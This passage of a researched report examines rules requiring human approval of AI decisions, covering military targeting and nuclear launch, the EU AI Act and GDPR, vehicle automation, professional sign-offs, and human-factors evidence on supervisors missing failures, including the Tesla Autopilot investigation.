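The committee would also make the existing review process a legal requirement and set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Military AI has no equivalent of the public crash reports on robotaxis, so even a secret repository would help the department learn from errors. The Pentagon's independent testing office would have to check that the weapons work against an enemy who adapts. But the administration had proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds, which would leave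 it unable to test many more weapons thoroughly.

None of this was law by early December. *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) reports that the full House had passed its version of the bill by mid-October, while the Senate's was still the committee's draft. In a later text dated December 8, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the part on research and testing mentions human judgment or nuclear launch. The Senate committee's rules could appear in another part, but Congress often drops one chamber's provisions from the final bill, so they remain uncertain until it becomes law.

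### What ten AI projects reported

The effect of these rules also depends on whether the people who build military AI follow them. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined this in October 2026. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, the department had reported 378 AI uses by February. The report concerns a set of guidelines known as Responsible AI, which ask for oversight, verification and monitoring, among other things. The guidelines come from a 2021 memo, and the GAO official who led the review told a reporter that the memo does not have the force of a department instruction.

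GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. The projects included software that identifies targets, processes surveillance data or helps with tactical decisions. NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) gives the main results:

| Finding | Number out of ten |
|---|---|
| Officials whose teams had identified risks in using the system in operations | 6 |
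| Officials who said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines | 4 |
| Officials who did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |
| Authorised posts filled in the division that helps teach the guidelines | 3 |

The first result isn't necessarily bad, because careful teams look for risks and usually find some. The four teams that reported no risks may have had safe projects or may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more worrying. Unless someone monitors a targeting model after deployment, nobody will notice when a change in enemy camouflage raises its error rate.

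Ten projects are less than 3% of 378, too few to show how common these problems are across the department. Some of the projects were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the guidelines. The staffing figure does not depend on the sample. The Pentagon authorised ten posts in 2023 and had filled three by February 2026. GAO said it was unlikely to fill the rest. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to deal with the shortage but had not acted on it by October 22.

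### Nuclear weapons

Governments come closest to agreeing on the need for a human decision when it comes to nuclear weapons, where a mistake would be worst. When Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru in November 2024, they affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain, France and the United States had made a similar commitment in 2022. Neither statement is a treaty or includes a way to check what another country's software does.

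American law also stops short of a prohibition. In the defence act for 2025, Congress made it US policy that AI should not weaken the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires deliberate human action. The act sets no penalty for ignoring this policy. A framework that accompanied a Biden memorandum in October 2024 was stricter and forbade agencies to remove the human in the loop from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. NSPM-11 rescinds that memorandum "and associated guidance", which seems to include the framework.

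The Senate committee's draft would fill the gap by forbidding the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association, members of both parties had sought such a ban since 2023. The draft does not include a ban on using AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill.

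A rule that bars AI from making the launch decision still lets it advise, and bad advice could be just as dangerous. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, which was triggered when satellites detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Petrov had no authority to launch missiles. His job was to tell his superiors whether the warning was real. A government could replace him with a language model without breaking a rule that covers only the launch decision. Its leaders would still decide whether to launch, but they might have to do so within minutes, based only on a confidently worded report of an attack.

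The usual objections to requiring human approval are weaker for nuclear weapons than for other weapons. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines can retaliate even if it waits until enemy warheads have landed, so it does not need to respond faster than a human can decide. This is probably why the United States and China could agree on human control of nuclear launches when countries cannot agree on human control of drones.

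### The Red Cross and the Geneva talks

For conventional weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, has proposed much stricter limits than the Pentagon's. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only things that are military by nature, such as a tank or a radar, and only for a limited time in a limited area without civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

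Of the rules in the major proposals, the ban on unpredictable weapons comes closest to excluding generative models from choosing targets. It does not name these models, but it could cover them because nobody can yet predict when they will hallucinate. A manufacturer might argue that the weapon's effects are predictable if a runtime guard confines it to an empty stretch of sea, whatever the model proposes. Negotiators would therefore have to settle whether the rule applies to the model or to the whole weapon.

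Even the ICRC does not propose that a person approve every attack. Its proposed rules could allow the drone that hunts for radars in the desert if an operator could call it back. They differ most from American policy on weapons that target people, which the ICRC would ban and the Pentagon would allow after a senior review.

Governments have discussed such rules in Geneva since 2013, under a treaty on conventional weapons. Just Security attributes the slow progress partly to disagreement about what an autonomous weapon is. The United Nations had hoped for a binding agreement by 2026. In December 2024, 166 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on the subject and three opposed it. But the Geneva talks work by consensus, so a single country can block a decision.

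On November 21, 2026, the Geneva conference agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draft a text. Governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. The decision is an advance after thirteen years of discussion, but it does not yet restrict any weapons.

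### Limits set by contract

While governments negotiated, Anthropic tried to set its own limit on how the military used its AI. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic later asked how the military was using its model Claude, and officials began to worry that the company might object to some operations. The Pentagon reportedly asked the companies to permit the use of their models for "all lawful purposes".

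Anthropic was willing to relax its usual terms but refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not object to such weapons in principle and said they might prove critical for national defence. He objected because today's leading models "are simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". Cummings makes a similar argument, and both arguments could stop applying if the models improved.

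The government reacted in late February 2026. Trump banned federal agencies from using Anthropic's technology, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems. Hegseth also directed the department to bar its contractors from working with Anthropic and gave the military up to six months to replace the company's products.

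Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on March 9. A federal district court in California temporarily blocked them on March 26. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend them while it considered the case. According to the Congressional Research Service, this undid the California ruling. Both decisions concerned only what should happen during the litigation, and by late April the courts had not finally decided whether the government had acted lawfully.

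Other companies accepted the Pentagon's wording. At the end of February, OpenAI announced an agreement that allows all lawful uses. The company says its models may not independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Directive 3000.09 does not generally require human control of each attack, so this clause forbids less than it seems to. OpenAI also says the contract refers to the rules in force when the company signed it, so later changes to the directive should not loosen the contract's limits. It adds that the models run only on remote servers, not on board a weapon. Elon Musk's xAI also reportedly agreed to all lawful uses.

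The government has a reasonable argument against letting suppliers set such limits. Voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company, and an army cannot depend on software that its maker might switch off during a war. In NSPM-11, the White House tells agencies to make sure, through contracts or otherwise, that no company can switch off its software this way. As far as the law permits, agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

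Refusing a use in advance is different from cutting off an army in the middle of an operation. The Pentagon knew which two uses Anthropic would not allow and could have bought another model for them. It also had no known need for Claude in autonomous weapons, since the Congressional Research Service found no public evidence that the department was using Claude or any other leading model inside one.

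The dispute mainly showed that a contract can do little to keep generative models out of weapons. A contract binds only one supplier, and a government can punish that supplier and buy from its competitors. According to GAO, the Pentagon's AI strategy has also, since January 2026, favoured models without usage restrictions that might limit lawful military applications. A company that sets such restrictions now risks losing sales to the Pentagon.

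### Speed, jamming and the enemy's choices

Some opponents of mandatory human approval think it would make armies weaker without making them much safer. Sebastian Elbaum, a computer scientist, and Jonathan Panter, a former naval officer, cite the speed of combat, the loss of communications and adversaries' choices.

The argument that human approval takes too long is strongest for missile defence. If a ship's radar is 20 metres above the water, the curve of the Earth hides a missile flying at 5 metres until it is about 28 kilometres away. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second would then hit the ship in about 90 seconds, and one travelling at 900 metres per second would hit it in about 30 seconds. If eight missiles arrive together and an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, the approvals alone take 80 seconds.

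A captain can instead switch on the automatic defences when an attack seems likely, and watch for airliners and friendly aircraft. The directive exempts supervised defensive weapons for this reason. The captain still decides, but for a period and a kind of target rather than for each missile. Identifying targets is also easier for these defences than for a weapon that must distinguish combatants from civilians, because few harmless objects fly toward a ship just above the waves at 900 metres per second.

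Lost communications are a harder problem. If a drone needs approval just before it strikes, the enemy can defeat it by jamming the radio. But a person can often choose the target before the link fails. According to Just Security, early versions of the American Switchblade 600 could pursue a target that an operator had already selected, even without a connection. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian airfields with small drones. Operators chose the final groups of targets on their screens, and the drones could adjust their paths after losing the signal.

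Restricting a drone to the target its operator selected works well against parked bombers, but a tank may move before the drone arrives. If the tank has driven into a forest, the drone will return without attacking or crash. Russia's V2U drone reportedly looks for targets by itself, and it can attack without contact with an operator. An army that forbids this gives up some attacks that would have succeeded, but it also avoids attacks in which a drone mistakes a tractor for a tank and nobody can correct it.

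The third argument is that an enemy may not accept the same limits. Inspectors would struggle to verify an agreement, because a drone that waits for approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update can turn one into the other in minutes. In his memorandum, Trump accuses competitors of using autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. If that is true, a country that requires approval could lose drones and soldiers to one that does not.

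An enemy's fast weapons are a good reason to automate the defence against them, but they do not justify removing human approval everywhere. They are a weaker reason to let a drone choose targets in a town, where the main danger is hitting the wrong people and a faster decision may only produce that error sooner. Destroying a civilian vehicle, such as a tractor, also gives an army no military advantage.

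In a January speech quoted by NPR, Hegseth argued more broadly for speed. He complained that the Pentagon's staffing and committee cycles take months or years, and said the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". This is an argument for buying and deploying AI quickly, but it does not show that an officer has too little time to check a target. A department could shorten its procurement from three years to six months and still require a person to approve each strike.

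The time available for a decision also differs greatly between a ship under attack and a headquarters planning an attack. Many of the headquarters' targets are buildings, which will still be there the next day. If officers have only seconds to examine one, it is usually because their commanders have decided how many targets to attack that day.

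## Where civilian law and workplaces require a human decision

European law is more specific than American military policy about what a human reviewer must be able to do. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires that an overseer be able to ignore a system's output and stop the system, among other things. But the Act seldom requires a person to approve each output, it excludes military systems, and its oversight rules do not apply yet. Older laws and professional duties already require a human decision in many civilian jobs.

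### What the EU AI Act requires of an overseer

The oversight rules cover systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, credit scoring, face recognition or ranking emergency calls. Others are safety parts of a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift. The Act does not exclude generative models from either group. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, gives generative AI its own code in the list of technologies that official assessors can apply to examine.

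Suppose a city uses a model to rank emergency calls, and the model puts a man with jaw pain, which can be a sign of a heart attack, near the bottom of the queue. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the developer to design the system so that the dispatcher can understand its limitations, interpret the ranking correctly and notice when something is wrong. The dispatcher must also be able to ignore or reverse the ranking, and to stop the system in a safe state, which here would mean without losing any calls. The design must help dispatchers stay aware of their own automation bias.

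Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, an organisation that uses a high-risk system, such as the city, must also assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The organisation must suspend use of the system if it has reason to think the system is dangerous even when staff follow the instructions.

Neither article requires the dispatcher to approve the ranking before an ambulance leaves. Under the Act, oversight has to match the risk and the system's autonomy, so it may be enough to have a dispatcher who watches an automatic queue and can intervene, which is called a human "on the loop" when the system is a weapon.

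Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is an exception because nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. But the second reviewer adds little if both misread the same blurred picture in the same way.

EU or national law can waive the two-person check as disproportionate for police, border, migration and asylum authorities. These authorities are probably the main users of such systems. However, police may not rely solely on a match made after the event to take a decision that harms someone's legal position.

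### How to test whether oversight is effective

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define how effective it must be. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two kinds of test. One is a checklist, which an auditor could use to confirm that the system has a stop button and that the dispatchers have attended a course on automation bias. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) proposes similar checks, such as whether an operator can take control at any time. These checks are easy to run, but the dispatchers could pass all of them and still leave the man with jaw pain in the queue.

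An experiment would mix wrong rankings into the dispatchers' work and count how many they correct. To show with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors, the dispatchers would have to catch all 59 planted errors, because with a 5% miss rate the chance of doing so is just under 5% (0.95⁵⁹). That is a small test compared with driving 275 million miles. But Langer and colleagues point out that such studies need expert staff, results from one job may not apply to another, and nobody knows how often to repeat the studies after software updates or staff changes. Dispatchers who know about the test may also be more careful than usual.

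European standards bodies are drafting the standard prEN 18229-1 to turn Article 14 into practical steps. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), AI agents will be a hard case because the right kind of oversight has to be determined for each situation, and no existing control software meets that requirement.

### Later dates, and other rules for vehicles and weapons

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026. The July amendment postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from December 2, 2027, to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from August 2, 2028, to those that are high-risk because they are part of a regulated product.

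Even then, a developer can keep selling a system that was on the market before the relevant date, as long as its design does not change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed. The exemption may not last long for products built on generative models, because developers update them often, but someone will have to decide which updates are significant.

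Article 14 will not apply directly to cars or aircraft. They belong to a group of products that the EU regulates through separate laws, listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 49*. When the Commission writes new rules under those laws, it must take the Act's high-risk requirements "into account". That wording doesn't oblige it to copy them, so a driverless car need not have an overseer with a stop button. The amendment moved factory machinery into the same group but set a stricter condition. By August 2028, the Commission must add safety requirements for machinery that reflect the Act's.

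The Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*). If a company sells the same recognition software to an army and a city police force, the police version still has to comply. The line between national and public security is hard to draw in practice, according to a commentary on the legal website Verfassungsblog. Lawmakers justified the exemption on the grounds that public international law is a more suitable framework for military AI (Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*). But governments have not yet agreed on any binding international rule about human control of autonomous weapons.

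### When a score is really the decision

Since 2018, Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them in a similarly significant way. An automatic refusal of a loan is a typical example.

A company may automate such a decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. The person must then at least be able to get a human review, give their side and contest the result. This review happens after the decision, which may be good enough for a loan but would be too late for a missile or a car.

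A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having a person formally make each decision. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered a version of this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for the data behind her score. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

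The court rejected this argument and ruled that calculating a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. SCHUFA's scoring was therefore prohibited unless one of the exceptions applied. If the court had accepted the argument, nobody would have had to explain the refusal, because SCHUFA would not have made a decision and the lender did not know how the score was calculated.

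The court's reasoning is relevant to the dispute over target recommendations, even though the GDPR does not govern military targeting. If officers approve nearly every target that a model recommends, then by that reasoning the model is making the decisions. But the ruling depends on a factual finding about how banks behaved (Verfassungsblog, 2023). A high rate of agreement is also ambiguous, since a careful reviewer would agree almost every time with a model that was almost always right. The important evidence is how reviewers respond when the model is wrong.

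*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) argues that Article 22 of the GDPR concerns only whether a human took part in a decision, whereas Article 14 of the AI Act requires the oversight to be effective. A supervisor who can stop a system may therefore protect people better than a clerk who approves everything. The paper slightly overstates the contrast, because European data protection authorities have said since 2018 that a token gesture does not satisfy Article 22. They expect the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision.

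The European Commission has proposed loosening Article 22, which EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, describes as a move away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* later reported that a first draft compromise between the member states had dropped this change. The member states agreed their position on the wider reform on October 21, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), and now have to negotiate with the European Parliament. The existing Article 22 remains in force until they finish.

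### Who must be able to intervene in a car

Carmakers and regulators describe automated driving with six levels defined by SAE International. The levels are a classification, not a law, and they do not depend on whether the software contains a generative model.

| SAE level | What the car does | Who must be ready to intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or brakes briefly in an emergency | The driver, who does all the driving |
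| 1 | Controls either steering or speed | The driver, at all times |
| 2 | Controls both | The driver, at all times and without being asked |
| 3 | Drives by itself in certain conditions | The driver, when the car asks |
| 4 | Drives by itself in certain conditions and can bring itself to a safe stop | Nobody |
| 5 | Drives by itself wherever a person could | Nobody |

The main UN rule for level 3, Regulation 157, covers cars that keep their lane on motorways at up to 130 km/h. The car must check that the driver is in the seat, belted and awake. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must bring itself to a stop, but normally not until at least ten seconds after the request. At 130 km/h it travels about 360 metres in that time, so it has to handle sudden events without the driver.

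Driverless services raised a more basic legal problem because the 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic requires every moving vehicle to have a driver. Since an amendment took effect in July 2022, an automated system can satisfy this requirement if it complies with national law. A broader UN regulation, drafted for a vote in June 2026, relies mainly on a safety case and audits of the manufacturer. The EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles allow a remote operator to help the car but not to drive it.

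German law requires a human decision in some situations. Since 2021, it has allowed driverless vehicles to operate in approved areas if a "technical supervisor" outside the vehicle can switch them off and approve unusual manoeuvres. If a fallen tree blocks the lane and the car would have to cross a solid line to pass it, the car stops, proposes a way round and sends the supervisor the data needed to judge it. The supervisor then approves the manoeuvre or leaves the car where it is. The car must not carry out an approved manoeuvre that would endanger people.

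The supervisor's approval is a true sign-off, and it works because a stopped car can usually wait. The supervisor has no such role when a child runs into the road. Approvals can also pile up if a power cut stops many cars at once, as happened to Waymo's remote staff in San Francisco.

American federal law does not require a person to supervise a driverless car, and the states make most of the rules on how such cars operate. California requires a communication link between the car and a remote operator. In Waymo's system, remote staff respond to queries from the car while it continues to drive itself. Waymo largely chose this division of work itself. In Britain, a law passed in 2024 will make a licensed operator responsible for journeys with nobody in charge on board. The government plans to bring it fully into effect in the second half of 2027.

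### A doctor and an insurer

In workplaces, the duty to sign can come from law, professional rules or company policy. A court or regulator can enforce a law, and doctors or lawyers who breach a professional duty can lose their licences. A company policy applies only to the company's staff, and managers can relax it when work piles up.

Suppose a model suggests a dose of blood thinner for a patient. The doctor sees the suggestion next to the patient's record and laboratory results, which may show a kidney problem that the model did not account for. By signing the prescription, the doctor takes responsibility for the dose. If it harms the patient, a court will usually compare the doctor's conduct with that of a competent doctor, and following a model's advice is no defence in itself. The doctor's responsibility is mainly a professional duty, backed by malpractice law.

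American law also gives developers a reason to make such checks possible. Some software that advises doctors is not regulated as a medical device if, among other conditions, the doctor can independently review the basis for its recommendation. A language model that gives a dose and a convincing explanation may not meet this condition, because the explanation does not necessarily match how the model arrived at the dose.

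California's Senate Bill 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. A licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical question, must make that decision. Suppose a surgeon asks an insurer to pay for a back operation, and a model recommends refusal because the patient has not had enough physiotherapy. The reviewer, who has never met the patient, must consider the surgeon's recommendation and the patient's medical history and individual circumstances. If the insurer refuses, it must tell the surgeon who was responsible for the decision.

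The law deliberately lets software approve the operation but not refuse it, because a wrong refusal can injure the patient, while a wrong approval mostly costs the insurer money. An army could apply the same principle by letting a model remove a building from a target list but requiring a person to add one.

Insurers must also review their software's performance regularly and let regulators inspect it. But the law sets no minimum time for reviewing a case, and it does not require insurers to measure how many wrong refusals their reviewers let through. A reviewer who reads only the model's summary and ignores the patient's history breaks the law, though a regulator will find that hard to prove from the reviewer's signature.

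### A lawyer filing a document

A lawyer who files a brief in an American federal court must sign it. By signing, the lawyer certifies under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure that, as far as they can tell after a reasonable inquiry, the legal arguments have a basis in law and the factual claims have or are likely to have supporting evidence. The rule is older than generative AI and applies whether or not the lawyer used it to write the brief.

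If a language model drafts the brief, the text will be fluent, but some of the cases it cites may not exist and others may not support the argument. The lawyer can look up each case in a legal database, which does not depend on the model. Checking thirty citations at five minutes each takes two and a half hours, perhaps less than writing the brief would have taken. The officer in the warehouse example has no comparable way to look up who is inside a building today.

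The lawyer is personally responsible for a false citation, and the court can impose a fine or other penalty. The American Bar Association said in 2024 that lawyers' professional duties also require them to check a generative model's work, with the amount of checking depending on the task. A law firm's own policy may require a second lawyer to open every cited case, but skipping that second check does not by itself break Rule 11.

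Courts have another safeguard in the opposing lawyer, who is paid to find mistakes and usually has weeks to do so. A judge can then correct most errors before they cause much harm. Targeting has no such safeguard, because nobody represents the people in a targeted building before a strike.

### Hangars and control rooms

Aviation and nuclear power have some of the strictest sign-off rules. A mechanic at an American airline who replaces part of an aircraft's flight controls signs for the work. For jobs where a mistake could endanger the aircraft, an authorised inspector who did not do the work must also check it, examining the part itself as well as the paperwork. A generative model could write the work instructions or summarise the aircraft's history, but the mechanic and the inspector would still be responsible for what they signed, and the regulator could suspend their certificates.

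American airlines must also monitor whether their inspection programmes work and must correct any weaknesses. This monitoring resembles the experiment that Langer and colleagues describe, except that airlines have to learn mostly from real defects and audits.

In an American nuclear plant, only licensed operators, or trainees under their direction, may work the reactor's controls. In an emergency, they may take a step that the plant's licence forbids if no permitted step would obviously protect the public equally well, but a licensed senior operator must approve it first. The senior operator sees instrument readings and alarms as well as any recommendation, and is responsible for the choice. Operators must pass an operating test every year, typically on a simulator that presents them with faults. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the nuclear regulator to overhaul its rules within 18 months,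 so the details may change.

Both industries nevertheless leave some urgent decisions to machines. A reactor's protection system shuts the reactor down automatically when readings cross fixed limits. Airliners carry a collision-avoidance system that issues an instruction to climb or descend if another aircraft comes too close. Pilots must follow that instruction even if an air traffic controller tells them the opposite, unless following it would be dangerous.

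International authorities clarified the pilots' rule after two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, in July 2002, killing all 71 people on board. A controller had told one crew to descend while their collision-avoidance system told them to climb, and they followed the controller. The other crew also descended, as their own system had told them to.

Requiring a human sign-off would be harmful in these cases because the human has too little time, and often less information than the machine. The machines also follow a small set of fixed rules that engineers can test thoroughly. A generative model that issued climb and descent commands would be just as fast, but there would be no comparable evidence that pilots should obey it.

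### What each rule requires and tests

| Decision | Rule | Required human act | Does the rule test that the review works? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acting on a remote face match | AI Act, Article 14 (law, from December 2027) | Two competent people separately confirm the match; some authorities can be exempt | No |
| Using other high-risk AI, such as call ranking | AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (law, from December 2027 or August 2028) | A competent person oversees the system and can override or stop it | It requires effective oversight, but there is no agreed test |
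| Refusing a loan | GDPR, Article 22 (law) | A person with real influence decides, unless an exception applies | Courts can examine how far a score determines the result |
| Taking over a level 3 car | UN Regulation 157 (law in countries that apply it) | The driver takes over when the car asks | Partly; the car checks that the driver is available |
| Approving an unusual manoeuvre by a driverless car in Germany | Road Traffic Act (law) | A remote supervisor approves the manoeuvre | No, but the car must refuse a dangerous one |
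| Prescribing a drug | Professional duty, with malpractice law behind it | The doctor signs | Only after harm |
| Refusing treatment in California | Senate Bill 1120 (law) | A licensed professional decides | Insurers must review the software, but need not measure reviewers' errors |
| Filing a brief in a US federal court | Rule 11 (law) and professional duty | The lawyer signs after a reasonable inquiry | Only afterwards, if somebody notices an error |
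| Checking every citation twice | Law firm's own rule (company policy) | A second lawyer opens each case | Only if the firm chooses to |
| Returning an airliner to service after a critical repair | US aviation regulations (law) | A mechanic signs and another person inspects | Yes; the airline must monitor its inspections |
| Departing from a reactor's licence in an emergency | US nuclear regulations (law) | A senior operator approves first | Partly; operators take regular tests |

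## Why people miss failures in systems they supervise

Many of these rules require only that a person watch the system and be able to stop it. The driver of a level 2 car has this job, and so does the on-the-loop operator of an armed drone. Unlike a doctor, who has to do something for every prescription, a supervisor may do nothing for hours and then have a few seconds to prevent a death.

### The work that automation leaves over

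*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the classic account of this problem in factories and power stations. Bainbridge noted that engineers who regard human operators as unreliable automate as much as they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the engineers could not automate, which usually include dealing with faults. Operators then take over only when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than they would in normal operation.

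A supervisor must notice when something has gone wrong. Bainbridge pointed out that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, and then asks a person to check it. Nobody can follow a fast computer's decisions step by step, so the operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. A driver can often do that, because a stopped truck is visible through the windscreen even if the software misses it. A drone operator who sees only the drone's own video and labels has less information to judge by.

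Automation can also hide a fault by compensating for it. If ice builds up on one wing, an autopilot can steer harder and harder against it while the aircraft continues to fly level. When the autopilot reaches its limit, the crew suddenly have an aircraft that is about to roll over. Bainbridge therefore wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. Generative models often fail without obvious signs, since a hallucination can be as fluent as a correct answer.

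### Long watches and rare faults

In the 1940s, the British psychologist Norman Mackworth studied why radar operators missed signals on long watches. Volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial in small steps, one per second. Twelve times every half hour it made a double step, and the volunteer had to press a key. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

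Mackworth's volunteers detected fewer signals as time passed, but they still caught almost three quarters of them at the end of two hours. Bainbridge therefore overstates the result in citing Mackworth for the claim that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Still, missing that many signals is unacceptable if each one could mean a death. Half-hour breaks prevented the decline.

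People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is called the prevalence effect, and breaks do not solve it. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered pictures, much like security staff checking luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. They gave up searching sooner when tools were rare.

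Experts also miss more when the thing they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into the normal work of a breast-screening clinic, where cancer is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the test images, but 12% when they read the same images as a set in which half showed cancer.

People can therefore miss a larger share of a system's errors when it makes fewer of them. Suppose operators check 10,000 labels and miss errors at the rates in the experiment with tools. They would miss 160 of the 1,000 errors if 10% of the labels were wrong, and 30 of the 100 errors if a better model got only 1% wrong. The better model is still safer, but cutting its errors by a factor of ten cuts the missed errors by a factor of only about five.

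### How long it takes to take over

A supervisor who notices a fault still has to understand the situation before acting. Bainbridge describes operators who came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing, but a driver who looks up from a phone has had no such preparation.

Eriksson and Stanton (2017) had 26 people ride in a simulated automated car at 70 mph, then asked them to take back control when there was no emergency. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds, and typically longer if they had been reading. Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies, many involving urgent situations, and found that people took about 2.7 seconds on average.

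These times measure when drivers start to act, which may be before they understand what is happening. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers with five seconds' warning acted sooner than drivers with seven, but checked their mirrors less and braked more. In a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), drivers took 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) covers 75 metres in five seconds. If a truck is standing 75 metres ahead, a driver who needs five seconds to take over from the automated system hits it without having braked. An attentive driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² stops after about 41 metres, 34 metres short of the truck. A drone operator has no more time to intervene if the drone is flying at the same speed towards a wrongly labelled truck at the same distance.

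### What investigators found about Tesla's Autopilot

The largest body of evidence from real roads concerns Tesla's Autopilot, a level 2 system that combines cruise control with automatic steering. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reviewed 956 crashes up to August 2023 in which Autopilot was allegedly in use. According to its *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path in 211 of them. Thirteen of those 211 crashes killed a total of 14 people.

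For 109 of the frontal crashes, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before the crash | Crashes |
|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 |

In more than half of these crashes, the driver had at least five seconds to react. In 82% of the 135 crashes with records of the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked only in the last second. In July 2023, a Tesla at highway speed hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural road in Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

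The drivers in these crashes had passed Tesla's own attention checks. NHTSA found that Autopilot had a weak system for keeping drivers engaged but gave them a strong impression of competence, a combination that made it an outlier among the level 2 systems the agency examined. If a driver adjusted the steering by hand, Autopilot resisted and then switched its steering off. Other makers' systems let the driver steer and then resumed, so drivers could participate without losing the assistance.

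Some drivers switched off automated steering without realising it while cruise control kept the car moving, a problem called mode confusion. NHTSA examined 55 crashes in which this happened, and in 43 of them the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver switched the steering off.

The investigation does not show how often drivers using Autopilot crash, or whether they crash more than other drivers. Tesla receives crash data mainly when an airbag or similar device goes off, and airbags deploy in only 18% of police-reported crashes. Crash files also leave out drivers who braked in time, so nobody knows how many Autopilot errors drivers have corrected. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a reply to Bainbridge, argues that engineers treat human variability as a liability although few of their safety measures would work without people's ability to adapt. Still, the crashes in which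 a hazard stayed in view for ten seconds are strong evidence that many drivers were not paying attention.

### Did the recall work?

In December 2023, after discussions with NHTSA, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all it had sold in the United States, and updated their software over the internet. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes, most of which had obvious limits.

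| Change | Limit |
|---|---|
| An option to start Autopilot with one pull of the lever, so that overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control | Off by default in cars already sold; drivers could change the setting even while driving |
| Stricter attention checks near traffic controls off the highway | Drivers could still use Autopilot there |
| More monitoring just after the driver starts Autopilot | Tesla later changed how sensitive it was |
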